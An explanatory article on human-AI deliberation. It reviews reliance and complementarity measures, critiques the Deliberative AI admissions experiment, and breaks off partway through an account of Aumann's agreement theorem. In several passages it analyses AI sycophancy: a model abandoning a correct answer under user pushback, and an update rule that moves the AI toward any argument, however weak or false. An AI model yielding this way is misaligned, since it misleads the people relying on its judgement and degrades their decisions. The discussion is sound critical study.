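# Human-AI deliberation: when people and models argue over conflicting predictions and reasons

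## What it means for a person and a model to argue about a prediction

Human-AI deliberation is an exchange of reasons between a person and an AI model that have reached different answers about the same case. Either may revise their answer, and the person then decides. This differs from the usual arrangement in fields such as medicine, criminal justice and university admissions, where a model makes a recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it.

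An admissions officer and a model might assess the same applicant to a graduate programme. Both start from an average applicant's chance of admission, say 50%, and add or subtract points for each part of the file. The officer subtracts 5 points for the grades, adds 3 for the recommendation letters and subtracts 6 for the personal statement, reaching 42%, a rejection. The model adds 13 for the grades and 3 for the letters and subtracts 4 for the statement, reaching 62%, an offer. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use this disagreement over the grades in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* to show what a person and a model might discuss. The other numbers are made up.

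The answer each side gives, "reject" or "62%", is its *prediction*. The reasons it gives are its *rationale*, which Ma and colleagues divide into a dimension (the grades), an opinion on that dimension (minus 5, or plus 13), and evidence for the opinion. The officer's evidence might be that the applicant's college gives high marks freely. The model's evidence comes from patterns in the records used to train it.

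The officer's estimate of 42%, made before seeing the model's 62%, is the *initial judgement*. Researchers record it because otherwise they can't tell whether an officer who chooses "admit" changed their mind or would have chosen it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected an initial judgement.

The person and the model disagree mostly about the grades, which account for 18 of the 20 points between their predictions.

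### Four combinations

Predictions can match or not, and so can rationales, which gives four combinations.

| Prediction | Rationale | Example | What "accept" or "reject" leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Both admit because of the grades | Nothing much |
| Same | Different | Both admit, the model for the grades and the officer for the letters | The dispute about the grades |
| Different | Same | Both see decent grades and a thin statement, but only the model admits | The shared reasons |
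| Different | Different | The applicant above | Which reasons the officer objects to |

Most software for AI-assisted decisions only lets a person accept or reject a recommendation as a whole, and the recommendation stays the same whatever the person thinks. This works tolerably for the top and bottom rows but fails for the middle ones.

Suppose an admissions officer and a model both start at 50% and put an applicant at 65%. The officer subtracted 5 points for the grades and added 20 for glowing letters, while the model added 13 for the grades and 2 for the letters. Because the totals match, the officer clicks "accept" and doesn't discover that they weighed the grades and letters differently. The next applicant has the same grades but unremarkable letters that neither counts for or against, so the officer's prediction is 45% and the model's is 63%.

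The third row shows the opposite problem, where the officer and the model nearly agree on the reasons but reach different answers. Say the officer gives plus 5 for grades and minus 6 for the statement, and the model gives plus 6 and minus 5. They differ by only one point on each item, yet the officer arrives at 49% and the model at 51%, on opposite sides of the line. If the officer clicks "accept", they endorse an answer they don't hold, but clicking "reject" means turning down reasoning they almost entirely share.

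That last example also shows that "same" and "different" depend on a convention. The labels "admit" and "reject" clash even when the probabilities behind them, such as 49% and 51%, are practically identical. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, leave the rule open and suggest that two numbers might match if they fall within some tolerance. They acknowledge that, with a tolerance of 10 points, 42% matches 50% and 50% matches 58%, but 42% doesn't match 58%. Rationales are even harder to compare, because two written explanations can agree on letters, nearly agree on the statement and conflict on grades, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as agreement. Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, nonetheless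 use the four combinations to choose a tag for each message between person and model.

The case for caring about the middle rows rests on future applicants, and on any setting where a person has to justify the decision as well as make it. For this one applicant, the second row makes no difference to the outcome, since both sides were going to admit anyway.

### Facts, values and crossed purposes

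Either side could look up some of what is in dispute about the grades, such as whether the college marks generously and how much grades counted in this university's past decisions. Whoever has the figures should win that part of the argument. But two people who have seen every record may still disagree about how much grades *ought* to count.

Whether a prediction can be judged right or wrong depends partly on how the task is worded. "Will this applicant get an offer?" eventually has a right answer, but "Should this applicant get an offer?" may not. Ma and colleagues score predictions against the decision attached to each applicant in a data set, which is sensible if a score is needed. But an admissions officer who discounts grades on principle would then score worse because of a value, even after reading the application correctly. And a model trained on past decisions could favor applicants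 from one country because they did fare better in the past. That pattern would be accurate, but an admissions committee should refuse to use it as a reason.

The problem is harder when there is no data set to check the answer against. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, describe someone choosing between a promotion and time with their children, who cares most about the people close to them. An AI adviser might say to keep the family time because being present is how you care for children. It might give the same advice because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later, a reason this person doesn't share. Or it might say to take the promotion because the extra money is how you'll care for the family in the long run, which starts from the person's own value but leads to the opposite decision. The last two replies correspond to the middle rows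 of the table, but here nobody can say which adviser was accurate.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that disagreement calls for inquiry when a fact is uncertain, deliberation when there are competing proposals, and negotiation when interests conflict. They add that disagreement needn't mean anyone has made an error, and that reducing several people's positions to one recommendation can hide whose priorities won. The two sides may also simply be answering different questions. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of group judgements, separates unclear tasks from other sources of disagreement. If the officer is estimating who deserves a place and the model is estimating who will get one, rewording the question would help more than arguing.

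Real disputes usually mix questions of fact and value. An exchange could establish whether the promotion means working evenings, but how much those evenings are worth is up to the parent. An exchange might also make that choice clearer, but not more accurate.

### Measures for cases with a right answer

Suppose the officer and the model judge 100 applicants, yes or no, discuss the ones they disagree on, and later learn the truth.

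| Officer's initial judgement | Model's prediction | Final decision | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

Two more patterns are possible but don't occur here. The officer could abandon a right answer that the model shared, or correct an error that the model shared. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls all eight "reliance patterns".

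*Joint accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are right, here 50 + 12 + 16, or 78%. The officer alone would have scored 70% and the model alone 75%. Since 78% beats both, the pair achieves *complementarity*, the test that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) also apply to human-AI teams in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the test in terms of error. The pair's error must be lower than the smaller of the two individual errors, and here 22% is lower than 25%. A joint accuracy of 73% would have failed the test because, although the officer would have done better with the model's help, the university would have done better still using the model by itself.

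The joint decisions beat the model by three points because the officer rightly held out on 12 applicants and wrongly held out on 9. The 50 easy cases and the 16 in which the officer came round to a correct model count equally in both totals. The gain over the officer alone is 8 points, which is those 16 cases minus the 8 in which the officer gave up a correct answer. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision never departs from an answer both sides share, complementarity occurs exactly when both differences are positive. If the officer had wrongly held out on only four more applicants, joint accuracy would have dropped to 74% and complementarity would have vanished, even with the officer and the model individually as accurate as before.

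If the person and the model argue only when they disagree, they never discuss the five errors they share, so their accuracy can't exceed 95% even if they resolve every disagreement correctly.

Complementarity is a modest standard in some ways. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it is relative. A pair that gets 45% right meets it if its members get 40% and 42% right alone. It can only be computed once the correct answers are known, so it can't help the officer decide on the current applicant. It also ignores the time deliberation takes. A gain of three percentage points might be worth an extra minute per file but not twenty.

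*Over-reliance* means ending with the model's answer when it is wrong. The model was wrong about 25 applicants, and the officer ended up wrong on 13 of them, a rate of 52%. *Under-reliance* means ending with a wrong answer when the model's was right. This happened with 9 of the 75 applicants the model got right, or 12%. Ma and colleagues use these definitions, as does Johnson (2026) in *Raising the Stakes*. Definitions differ in other papers. Raees and Papangelis, for example, list a formula for over-reliance that divides right answers abandoned because of the model by all initial disagreements. For the same behaviour, that gives 8 out of 45, or 18%, so comparing over-reliance across studies requires checking the denominator first.

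The 52% has another flaw. It includes the five applicants whom the officer had already misjudged before seeing the model's answer. Was that reliance? There's no way to know, and for this reason He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, restrict their measure of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement. Two rates, introduced by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, do this:

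- *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who starts out wrong adopts the answer of a model that is right. Here it is 16 out of 25, or 64%.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who starts out right resists a model that is wrong. Here it is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

The two rates are most useful together. Someone who always gives in scores 100% on adopting good advice and 0% on resisting bad advice, while someone who never gives in scores the reverse. A person can raise both rates only by telling good advice from bad.

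Even so, a low score doesn't necessarily mean a person is gullible. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual idea of appropriate reliance lacks a proper statistical basis. They separate how often a person follows the model from how well the person can tell one situation from another. Suppose an officer can't tell when the model is wrong, and knows only that the model is right 75% of the time and officers 70%. The officer's best policy is to follow the model every time, even though this scores 100% on over-reliance and zero on resisting bad advice.

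The 100 applicants allow a rough version of the same separation. The officer ended with the model's answer in 24 of the 45 disagreements. If the officer had chosen those 24 at random, the expected joint accuracy would have been about 73%. The actual accuracy was 78%, so roughly five points came from choosing well when to follow the model.

All of these measures treat an answer as right or wrong. *Weight of advice* tracks movement along a scale instead. Divide how far the person moved by how far away the model was:

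weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (model − initial)

The officer who started at 42%, saw 62% and settled on 50% moved 8 points out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.4. Staying at 42% would give a weight of 0, moving to 62% would give 1, and retreating to 38% would give −0.2. The formula divides by zero if the two sides agree at the start, so it too needs a disagreement. The weight captures changes that the yes-or-no measures miss. For example, an officer who goes from 42% to 48% has a weight of 0.3 but still rejects the applicant.

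*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites earlier research to caution that an average weight of advice may conceal a mixture of strategies. Ten officers who each move 0.4 of the way toward the model's prediction produce the same average as four who adopt it fully and six who ignore it. Weight of advice also does not depend on who was right, so it is the only measure here that could apply to the promotion dilemma, provided the parent can express a leaning as a number.

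### What the evidence has to answer

To test whether arguing raises accuracy, a study has to compare it with the model alone and with showing people the model's answer without discussion. Arguing takes time, and a faster arrangement might be just as accurate.

The two disagreement rates show who gives way but not why, because an officer persuaded by a sound argument and an officer tired of arguing fall into the same row of the table. Finding out why requires varying the quality of the arguments and seeing whether people respond to it. The same question applies to the model, whose prediction can also change in a real exchange, although the table holds it fixed. A model that drops a correct answer because the user pushed back is showing *sycophancy*, a tendency to adopt the user's view without sufficient reason, and an officer can't learn much from arguing with it.

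The arithmetic above doesn't measure how being challenged affects a person's *sense of autonomy*, the feeling that a decision is their own and that nobody pressed them into it. An officer might decide correctly on all 100 applicants and still feel pushed, or get a fair number wrong and feel entirely in charge.

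## The case for arguing reason by reason

An admissions officer can accept a model's recommendation without thinking about it. In a proposal posted in March 2024 and revised for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Ma and colleagues describe this as one of two main problems with AI-assisted decisions. They cite experiments in which people rarely thought analytically about a model's suggestions, and so accepted bad ones and ignored good ones. Attempts to fix this with explanations, or with interfaces that force people to think harder, have had mixed results.

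The other problem is that an "accept" button doesn't let people accept only part of a model's reasoning. The officer, at 42%, and the model, at 62%, agreed about the letters but disagreed about the grades, and each had evidence the other lacked. They can't correct each other without a way to exchange that evidence.

Ma and colleagues propose settling the disagreement one reason at a time. The officer and the model each give a figure for how much every dimension of the file counts for or against the applicant. They then compare figures, discuss the ones that differ and revise them if the discussion warrants it. Defending a figure should make the officer think about it, and revising figures individually lets the officer accept only the good part of the model's rationale. Ma and colleagues call the framework Human-AI Deliberation and the system they built to test it Deliberative AI.

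Textbooks divide decision-making into seven steps, from identifying the problem to evaluating the results. Ma and colleagues place deliberation in the fourth, weighing the evidence, reasoning that in most AI-assisted tasks someone has already fixed the question, the information and the options. The officer and the model can therefore argue about how much the grades matter, but not about whether the file leaves out something important.

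### What the design takes from politics

Much of the design comes from research on deliberation among people, especially the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 to measure political debate. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses the index to score online policy discussions. It lists seven things the index assesses: engagement in the conversation, the level of justifications, their content, respect for groups, respect for demands, respect for counterarguments, and efforts to build consensus.

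Ma and colleagues adapt the index into five requirements. Both sides should have an equal chance to speak. The AI should give reasons and encourage the person to do the same. It should revise its views constructively rather than refuse to change them or simply yield. It should respond to what the person wrote and stay polite when it disagrees.

These are standards for how people talk, and a discussion could meet all of them and still reach the wrong answer. That's no objection in politics, where citizens arguably owe each other reasons even if no answer is correct. It is less clear that an admissions officer owes reasons to a regression model. If the aim is accuracy, the standards are justified only if they lead people to better decisions, which an experiment can test.

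### Four activities

The framework has four parts, which Ma and colleagues call eliciting thoughts, aligning them, discussion and updating.

The officer records their views using a slider for each attribute in the file, including test scores, grade point average, major, country and the strength of the letters. Every slider starts at zero. The officer drags it right if they think the attribute helps the applicant and left if they think it hurts, and the overall prediction changes to match the total. The model's figures stay hidden until the officer submits their own.

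Alignment means expressing both sides' opinions in the same unit, here percentage points of admission chance, so that they can appear side by side. The system summarises where the two agree and ranks their disagreements. In their analysis, Ma and colleagues counted a gap of 15 points or more as a conflict, so the 18-point gap over the grades is a conflict and the 2-point gap over the personal statement isn't.

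The AI then opens the discussion with the largest gap and asks the officer to justify their figure. The officer gives a reason or challenges the AI's figure, and the AI replies critically. After each round, the officer can update their figure, keep it or continue the discussion. They can also raise any other attribute at any time. The officer updates by moving a slider, and the AI updates by recalculating its own opinion. At the end, the officer checks the overall prediction before going to the next applicant.

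### Where the model's opinions come from

The model's opinions come from a linear regression, which multiplies each of an applicant's attributes by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Ma and colleagues used 100 synthetic applicant profiles that imitate the statistics of a US public university, each labeled from "strong reject" to "strong accept". They fitted the regression to 70 of the profiles, and on the other 30 it got "accept" or "reject" right 80% of the time.

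A prediction of 62% doesn't show how much the applicant's grades affected it. To measure this, the researchers used SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides the gap between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the attributes. Suppose a model receives an applicant's file one item at a time. The prediction starts at the average, 50%, rises to 60% with the grades, and reaches 66% with the letters. If the letters come first, they raise it to 52%, and the grades then raise it to 66%. The grades added 10 points in one order and 14 in the other, so SHAP gives them the average, 12. The letters added 6 and 2, so they get 4. These contributions total 16 points, the gap between 50% and 66%. SHAP contributions always add up to the gap, so a column of sliders can represent a prediction.

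For a linear model, the order makes no difference, at least if the calculation treats the attributes as independent. Each attribute's contribution is then its weight multiplied by its difference from the average. Suppose each grade point adds 50 percentage points to the prediction and the average GPA is 3.37. An applicant with a 3.63 is 0.26 above average, so the grades contribute 50 × 0.26 = +13 percentage points.

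Ma and colleagues cite SHAP's ability to capture interactions between attributes as an advantage, but a plain linear regression has no interactions to capture. Such a model gives a GPA the same value whatever the applicant's major. In a pilot study, though, about 10% of the points people raised were about combinations of attributes, such as how impressive a GPA above 3.5 is for an engineering applicant.

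Ma and colleagues mapped the four labels onto a scale from 0 to 100%, so 62% marks a position between rejection and acceptance. This doesn't ensure that the percentages are *calibrated*, which would mean that about 70% of the applicants rated at 70% get in.

### One message, seven steps

SHAP gives the size of an opinion but no reason for it, so the system also needs a way to find evidence and discuss it. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper language model when the study ran in August 2023, interprets what the person writes and puts the predictor's opinions into words. Ma and colleagues didn't want it to judge applicants because language models can make up plausible facts.

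In one example, an applicant has a GPA of 3.63. A participant objects that this is good but only a little above average, so it shouldn't help the applicant much.

1. The participant types the objection into the chat.
2. The system puts the message into a prompt that asks GPT-3.5 which attribute it concerns and what kind of point it makes.
3. GPT-3.5 labels the message as a point about GPA, and specifically about where this value falls among all applicants.
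4. The label determines which query to run on the predictor and its training data. The query finds that 3.63 is at the 80th percentile.
5. The result goes to a component called the Regulator.
6. The Regulator writes a new prompt that holds GPT-3.5 to this statistic and to the predictor's opinions.
7. GPT-3.5 writes a reply that acknowledges the concern and points out that 80% of applicants have a lower GPA.

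The reply is polite and relevant, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because it addresses the GPA's rank and the participant was talking about its distance from the average. If most applicants have similar grades, a GPA can be higher than 80% of the others and still be only slightly above the mean, so both sides could be right.

Ma and colleagues derived the labels from that pilot study, in which 30 people made 226 statements while arguing with an early version of the system. GPT-3.5 identified the type of statement correctly 96% of the time. Five of the six types have matching queries, such as how much an attribute matters overall, or how the prediction would change with a different value. The sixth and largest type, at 34%, covers points that no query can settle. One participant gave the statement of purpose extra weight because it's the only place where applicants present themselves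 in their own words. The system has no statistic for that, so GPT-3.5 has to answer using only the predictor's opinion.

### How the AI revises its opinion

GPT-3.5 also grades the person's argument on nine criteria, including clarity, relevance, evidence, logic and depth. The system averages the grades into a strength score, *S*, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). A separate tool estimates the predictor's uncertainty, *U*, also from 0 to 1. The AI's new opinion on the attribute is then a weighted average:

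new opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − U + S)

The AI's opinion counts in proportion to its certainty, and the person's in proportion to the strength of their argument. For the grades, the AI's opinion is +13 with an uncertainty of 0.4, and the officer's is −5 with an argument strength of 0.6. The AI's certainty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the same as the argument's strength, so each opinion gets half the weight. The new opinion is 6.5 − 2.5 = +4.

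| Argument strength | Weight on AI's +13 | Weight on officer's −5 | AI's new opinion | AI's overall prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +8.5 | 57.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +4.0 | 53.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +2.2 | 51.2% |

None of these arguments changes the AI's prediction from "admit" to "reject". Even a single argument with a perfect score would leave the prediction at 50.75%. But the officer can argue about the grades again. If a second argument also scores 0.6, the formula starts from +4 and gives −0.5, which lowers the overall prediction to 48.5%, a rejection.

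The AI's opinion can also only move towards the person's. Suppose the officer's whole case is that 3.63 is below average for this pool, which is false. A sensible colleague would stick to +13, and might even feel surer of it, but the formula moves the AI towards −5 unless the argument scores exactly zero. The AI also can't move past the officer's opinion. If it turned out that the college gives nearly everyone a 3.7, the evidence might justify −10, but the formula stops at −5. Ma and colleagues wanted an AI that avoids both rigid adherence to its first opinion and "blindly leaning towards others", but their formula guards against the first much better than the second.

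The predictor's uncertainty determines how far the AI can move toward the person's opinion. If the predictor has no uncertainty, the AI moves at most halfway, however good the argument. If the predictor is completely uncertain, the AI adopts the person's opinion in response to any argument that scores above zero.

The score measures how good an argument looks, so a false claim that is clear, relevant and detailed will get a good score. Two of the researchers scored the pilot arguments themselves to check GPT-3.5's scoring. Their agreement with it was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 therefore scores arguments much as the researchers do, but neither the model nor the researchers could check whether a claim was true, such as a claim that a particular college grades generously.

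Any change a participant wins also applies to only one applicant, because updating changes the figure on the screen but not the predictor. Ma and colleagues knew that their predictor favoured Americans. It added 11 points for applicants from the US and subtracted 4 for those from Asia. A participant could argue that deduction down for one applicant, but the next applicant from Asia would still start with 4 points off.

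### The experiment

Ma and colleagues recruited 174 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 153 who passed attention checks. All lived in the United States and had at some point won a place on an American graduate programme. After a tutorial and a practice case, each judged four applicants under one of three conditions:

- *Deliberative AI* (48 people) worked as described above.
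- *Ordinary explanations* (51 people) meant giving a prediction, then seeing the AI's prediction with a chart of its SHAP contributions, and then deciding.
- *People alone* (54 people) had no AI.

The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, using applicants on whom pilot participants and the AI had disagreed. Many were near the borderline. The predictor got 80% of the test files right, but only about half of these.

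| Measure | Deliberative AI | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.598 | 0.524 |
| Over-reliance | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Under-reliance | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Final decision matched the AI's | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Median weight of advice | 0.085 | 0.538 |
| Median time per applicant | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 5.52 |

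Every difference here is statistically significant except the one in under-reliance.

People who deliberated got about 2.4 of the four applicants right, compared with 2.1 for those who saw ordinary explanations. The published averages and spreads imply a rough 95% range of 1 to 14 percentage points for this advantage. People who deliberated weren't significantly more accurate than people working alone, who took a median of 23 seconds per applicant. The 2024 version reports this, while the 2025 version discusses only the gain over ordinary explanations. The group with explanations did slightly worse than people working alone, though that difference wasn't significant either. The experiment therefore doesn't establish complementarity. Deliberation may only have prevented some of the errors that a bare recommendation with a chart would have caused.

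Deliberation improved decisions only for applicants the AI had misjudged. When the AI was wrong, deliberation cut the share of wrong final decisions from 65% to 47%. When the AI was right, that share rose slightly, from 29% to 32%. With the two kinds of case equally common, the net gain is about 7.5 points, almost exactly the observed difference. A better model would misjudge fewer applicants, so deliberation would have fewer errors to correct.

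People who deliberated moved little toward the model's prediction, as measured by weight of advice. If the officer starts at 42% and the model predicts 62%, the deliberation group's median weight would bring the officer to 43.7%, and the officer would still reject the applicant. The explanation group's median would bring the officer to 52.8%, enough to make an offer. At least a quarter of those who deliberated didn't move at all.

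Ma and colleagues interpret participants' resistance to the AI's advice as critical thinking. Participants expressed doubts about the AI's opinions in 32% of conversations, conceded a point in 17%, and reflected on or corrected their own views in 15%. Another possible explanation is that people largely kept their initial judgements. Someone who ignored the AI entirely would have a weight of advice of zero and would be as accurate as a person working alone, and the deliberation group was not far from either. The study measured accuracy only for final decisions, so it can't show whether the discussions improved people's answers or left them unchanged. Some participants did change their answers, since the group adopted the AI's answer in 23% of initial disagreements.

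Ma and colleagues also stress that deliberation cut over-reliance without raising under-reliance. They contrast this with a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on *cognitive forcing*, which means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can rely on the AI. They say the extra effort in that experiment made people ignore good advice more often. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because under-reliance did rise by 3 points with deliberation. The rise wasn't significant, but with groups this small, the result is compatible with no rise at all or a rise of around 14 points.

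### What the participants said

In answers to open questions at the end, 43 of the 48 people who deliberated said the discussion had helped them make better-informed decisions. Asked how, 21 said it exposed problems with the AI, 18 said it gave them new information or perspectives, and 15 said it helped them notice and correct their own mistakes. One man valued learning the percentiles and how similar applicants had fared. These answers are encouraging, but the group's decisions weren't measurably better than those of people with no AI.

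Fifteen participants spotted bias in the AI's opinions. One asked, "Why does their country matter?" This is probably the best argument for going reason by reason, since a total of 62% alone would have hidden the deduction for country. But the chart in the explanation condition also showed how much each factor contributed to the AI's prediction. Deliberation added a chance to object and a system that asked people for their own views.

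Five people felt that the discussion reduced their agency, because the AI prompted them to think instead of waiting for their questions. Four found it mentally demanding. The deliberation group was also significantly less satisfied than people working alone, and one participant called it "annoying" to have to look for evidence to prove a point. Ratings of mental demand, effort and complexity didn't differ significantly between the three groups, even though deliberating took about ten times as long as working alone.

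Twenty-five of the 48 participants said the AI's changes of opinion improved the experience, and 19 felt that it had listened to them and respected their opinions. Six compared the experience to talking to a real person. But 11 thought the AI changed its opinion too much, others thought it didn't compromise enough, and 13 couldn't tell why or how it was changing. Three began to doubt the AI's initial opinions. The researchers had told everyone that the AI could revise its opinions but hadn't explained the rule it used to do so.

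One participant wondered whether the AI had really responded to his argument or "was just programmed to do so". Both were true, because the AI was programmed to move towards him and the score his argument received determined how far. Even a poor argument would have moved it somewhat. An AI that moves towards the user for an argument it has graded as weak is close to sycophancy by design, and feeling heard by it is little evidence that the user's reasons were good.

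Ma and colleagues raise a related worry about accountability. If the AI starts out right and a participant talks it into a wrong answer, it isn't clear who should take the blame.

The most common complaint about the AI, made by 15 people, was that it relied too much on data and too little on logic. Another 10 said it didn't consider their reasoning. This fits the pilot study, where a third of what people said had no matching query. One participant discounted a GPA of 3.6 because middle-ranking schools may mark more generously. The researchers thought the AI's replies to arguments like this lacked depth.

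### Which part helped?

Deliberation differed from ordinary explanations in several ways, only some of which involve arguing. The people who deliberated rated every attribute before seeing the AI's opinions, and they could learn things from the training data, such as percentiles, that the other group never saw. Their AI questioned them and made concessions, and they spent seven times as long on each applicant. Any of these differences could have reduced over-reliance.

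The sliders alone might explain much of the result. Someone who has just rated every attribute has worked out a position and may be reluctant to abandon it. Changing the overall prediction also means going back to change individual ratings, whereas people in the explanation condition could simply enter a new answer.

Ma and colleagues can partly answer this objection. People in the explanation condition also had to commit to a prediction before seeing the AI's, so the benefit of deliberation can't come just from making people decide first. That requirement also makes the baseline stronger than in many studies. But it doesn't rule out effects from the ratings, the extra data, the AI's concessions or the time. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it's "still unclear which components" produced the benefit and suggest removing them one by one, but they dropped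 that acknowledgment from the 2025 version.

Separating the ingredients would take comparisons along these lines:

| Ingredient | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Rating every attribute | Ordinary explanations, with and without the sliders |
| Extra data | Ordinary explanations, with and without percentiles on the screen |
| Time | The same file and no AI, for 30 seconds or for four minutes |
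| Talking | Sliders, data and equal time, with and without the chat |
| The AI's concessions | The same chat, with figures that move or stay fixed |

This is practical. For instance, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* compares people who reflect on a policy by talking with an AI, people who reflect unassisted, and people who do no structured reflection before the discussion.

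In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made an initial judgement and named the three features that mattered most to it. They then saw the AI's advice and could explore the reasons for it, either on a dashboard or in a conversation. Both groups over-relied on the AI, and a more fluent conversation run by language-model agents made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the system.

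Conversation alone, then, doesn't seem to protect people from bad advice. But the loan assistant only answered questions about the AI's advice, whereas Deliberative AI asks people to defend their own opinions and changes its position in response to some of what they say. That difference might explain the opposite results, because people benefit from being challenged or perhaps from seeing that the AI can change its position. The sliders could equally explain them. The two studies used different tasks and different models, so comparing them can't settle which explanation is right.

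The baseline may also have been a poor form of explanation. A chart of SHAP contributions shows that grades add 13 points, but not why. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested written explanations from a language model on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw the explanations got 72.5%, well above the model's own 60%. Those who saw explanations accepted more of the model's correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and recovered from more of its errors (47.5% against 27.5%).

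Nobody in that experiment had to argue. LSAT questions suit written explanations unusually well because a reader can check each step against the text of the question, which isn't possible with an admissions file. Still, a page of prose takes much less time to read than a four-minute discussion takes to hold, and it would be a fairer baseline for Deliberative AI than a bar chart.

### How far the result carries

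The participants had applied to graduate school, mostly for master's degrees, but they weren't admissions staff. They never saw a letter or a personal statement, because the data set reduces each to a strength score. They could argue about how much a strong letter should count, but not about whether the letter was strong, which an actual committee would probably spend much of its time discussing.

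Four applicants is also a small number, and adding more participants wouldn't fix that. The over-reliance result depends on the applicants the AI got wrong, about two of the four. If the AI's mistakes on those files were particularly easy to spot through discussion, other files might give a different result.

Ma and colleagues used only four applicants because pilot sessions with 8 or 10 took more than an hour, and after three or four cases people began dragging the sliders without discussing anything. They recommend deliberation for difficult, high-stakes decisions and advise against it for repetitive work such as content moderation. Admissions is arguably difficult and high-stakes but also repetitive, so an officer might reasonably save the discussion for borderline files, which is roughly what the experiment tested. Practice may help those who don't tire of it, since accuracy in the deliberation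 group tended to rise over the four cases, though the trend just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

GPT-3.5 was also several generations out of date by late 2026. Five participants complained that the AI forgot earlier parts of the discussion and 11 asked for shorter replies, and a current model should do better on both counts. A stronger model might also treat "a little above average" and "80th percentile" as compatible. It is harder to guess whether it would help people decide better, since the more fluent assistant in He and colleagues' experiment increased over-reliance. Restricting the language model to the predictor's opinions made sense when the language model was unreliable, but it may not now, because a current one might well draw on more information about graduate admissions than a regression fitted to 70 synthetic profiles.

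No one seems to have directly replicated the study. Later papers tend to cite it for its idea, and sometimes for more than it found. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) credits it with demonstrating that structured disagreement improves performance over conventional explanations. The experiment did find better performance, but it had no condition that isolated the effect of the disagreement. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) develops the idea differently, with an AI that builds on the person's own reasoning as they think instead of presenting a rival opinion to argue over.

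The closest successor is *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions*, which reports two experiments with 807 adults and 4,564 predictions. Participants estimated how likely various events were, explained their reasoning to a language model that disagreed with them, and then gave a final estimate. In the second experiment, participants had a financial incentive and the researchers registered their plans in advance. This work comes closer to testing arguing itself than the admissions study did, because it has far more people and predictions and its procedure is built around the conversation. The benefit in the title is for *inaccurate* predictions. An estimate that starts far from the truth has plenty of room to improve, but a disagreeing partner can easily make a good estimate worse. For someone deciding whether to argue with an AI, the net effect depends on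 both possibilities, because they won't know beforehand which kind of estimate they have.

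## The case for exchanging predictions until both sides agree

Deliberative AI depends on people putting their reasons into words, which is hard to do with some evidence. A doctor may learn something from how a patient reacts to touch without being able to describe it in a form a model can use. The doctor also can't read through the thousands of records behind the model's prediction. Work in economics and computer science suggests that the doctor and the model may not need to share this evidence. They can exchange only their predictions, revise them and repeat, and accuracy improves if both revise properly.

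### Why two Bayesians can't agree to disagree

The idea goes back to a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. It concerns two people estimating the chance of the same event, under three assumptions:

- *Common prior.* Before seeing any evidence, both give every possible state of the world the same probability.
- *Bayesian updating.* Both revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a probability.
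- *Common knowledge.* Each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Under these assumptions the two estimates must be equal. Alice's estimate is *p* in every situation that fits her and Bob's common knowledge, whatever she has privately seen, so the average over all those situations is also *p*. The same reasoning gives an average of *q* for Bob. Because they share a prior, the two averages are the same, so *p* equals *q*.

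Neither Alice nor Bob needs to know what evidence the other has. Suppose half the students on a graduate programme finish their degree. A model given an applicant's transcript predicts an 80% chance of finishing, and an officer who interviewed the applicant predicts 30%. Assume that the transcript and the interview are independent given the outcome, meaning that a good transcript doesn't make a good interview more likely among students who finish, or among those who drop out.

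Averaging the two predictions gives 55%. Bayes' rule multiplies odds instead. A chance of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The starting odds were even, so these figures measure the strength of the evidence alone. Multiplying them gives

4 × 3/7 = 12/7

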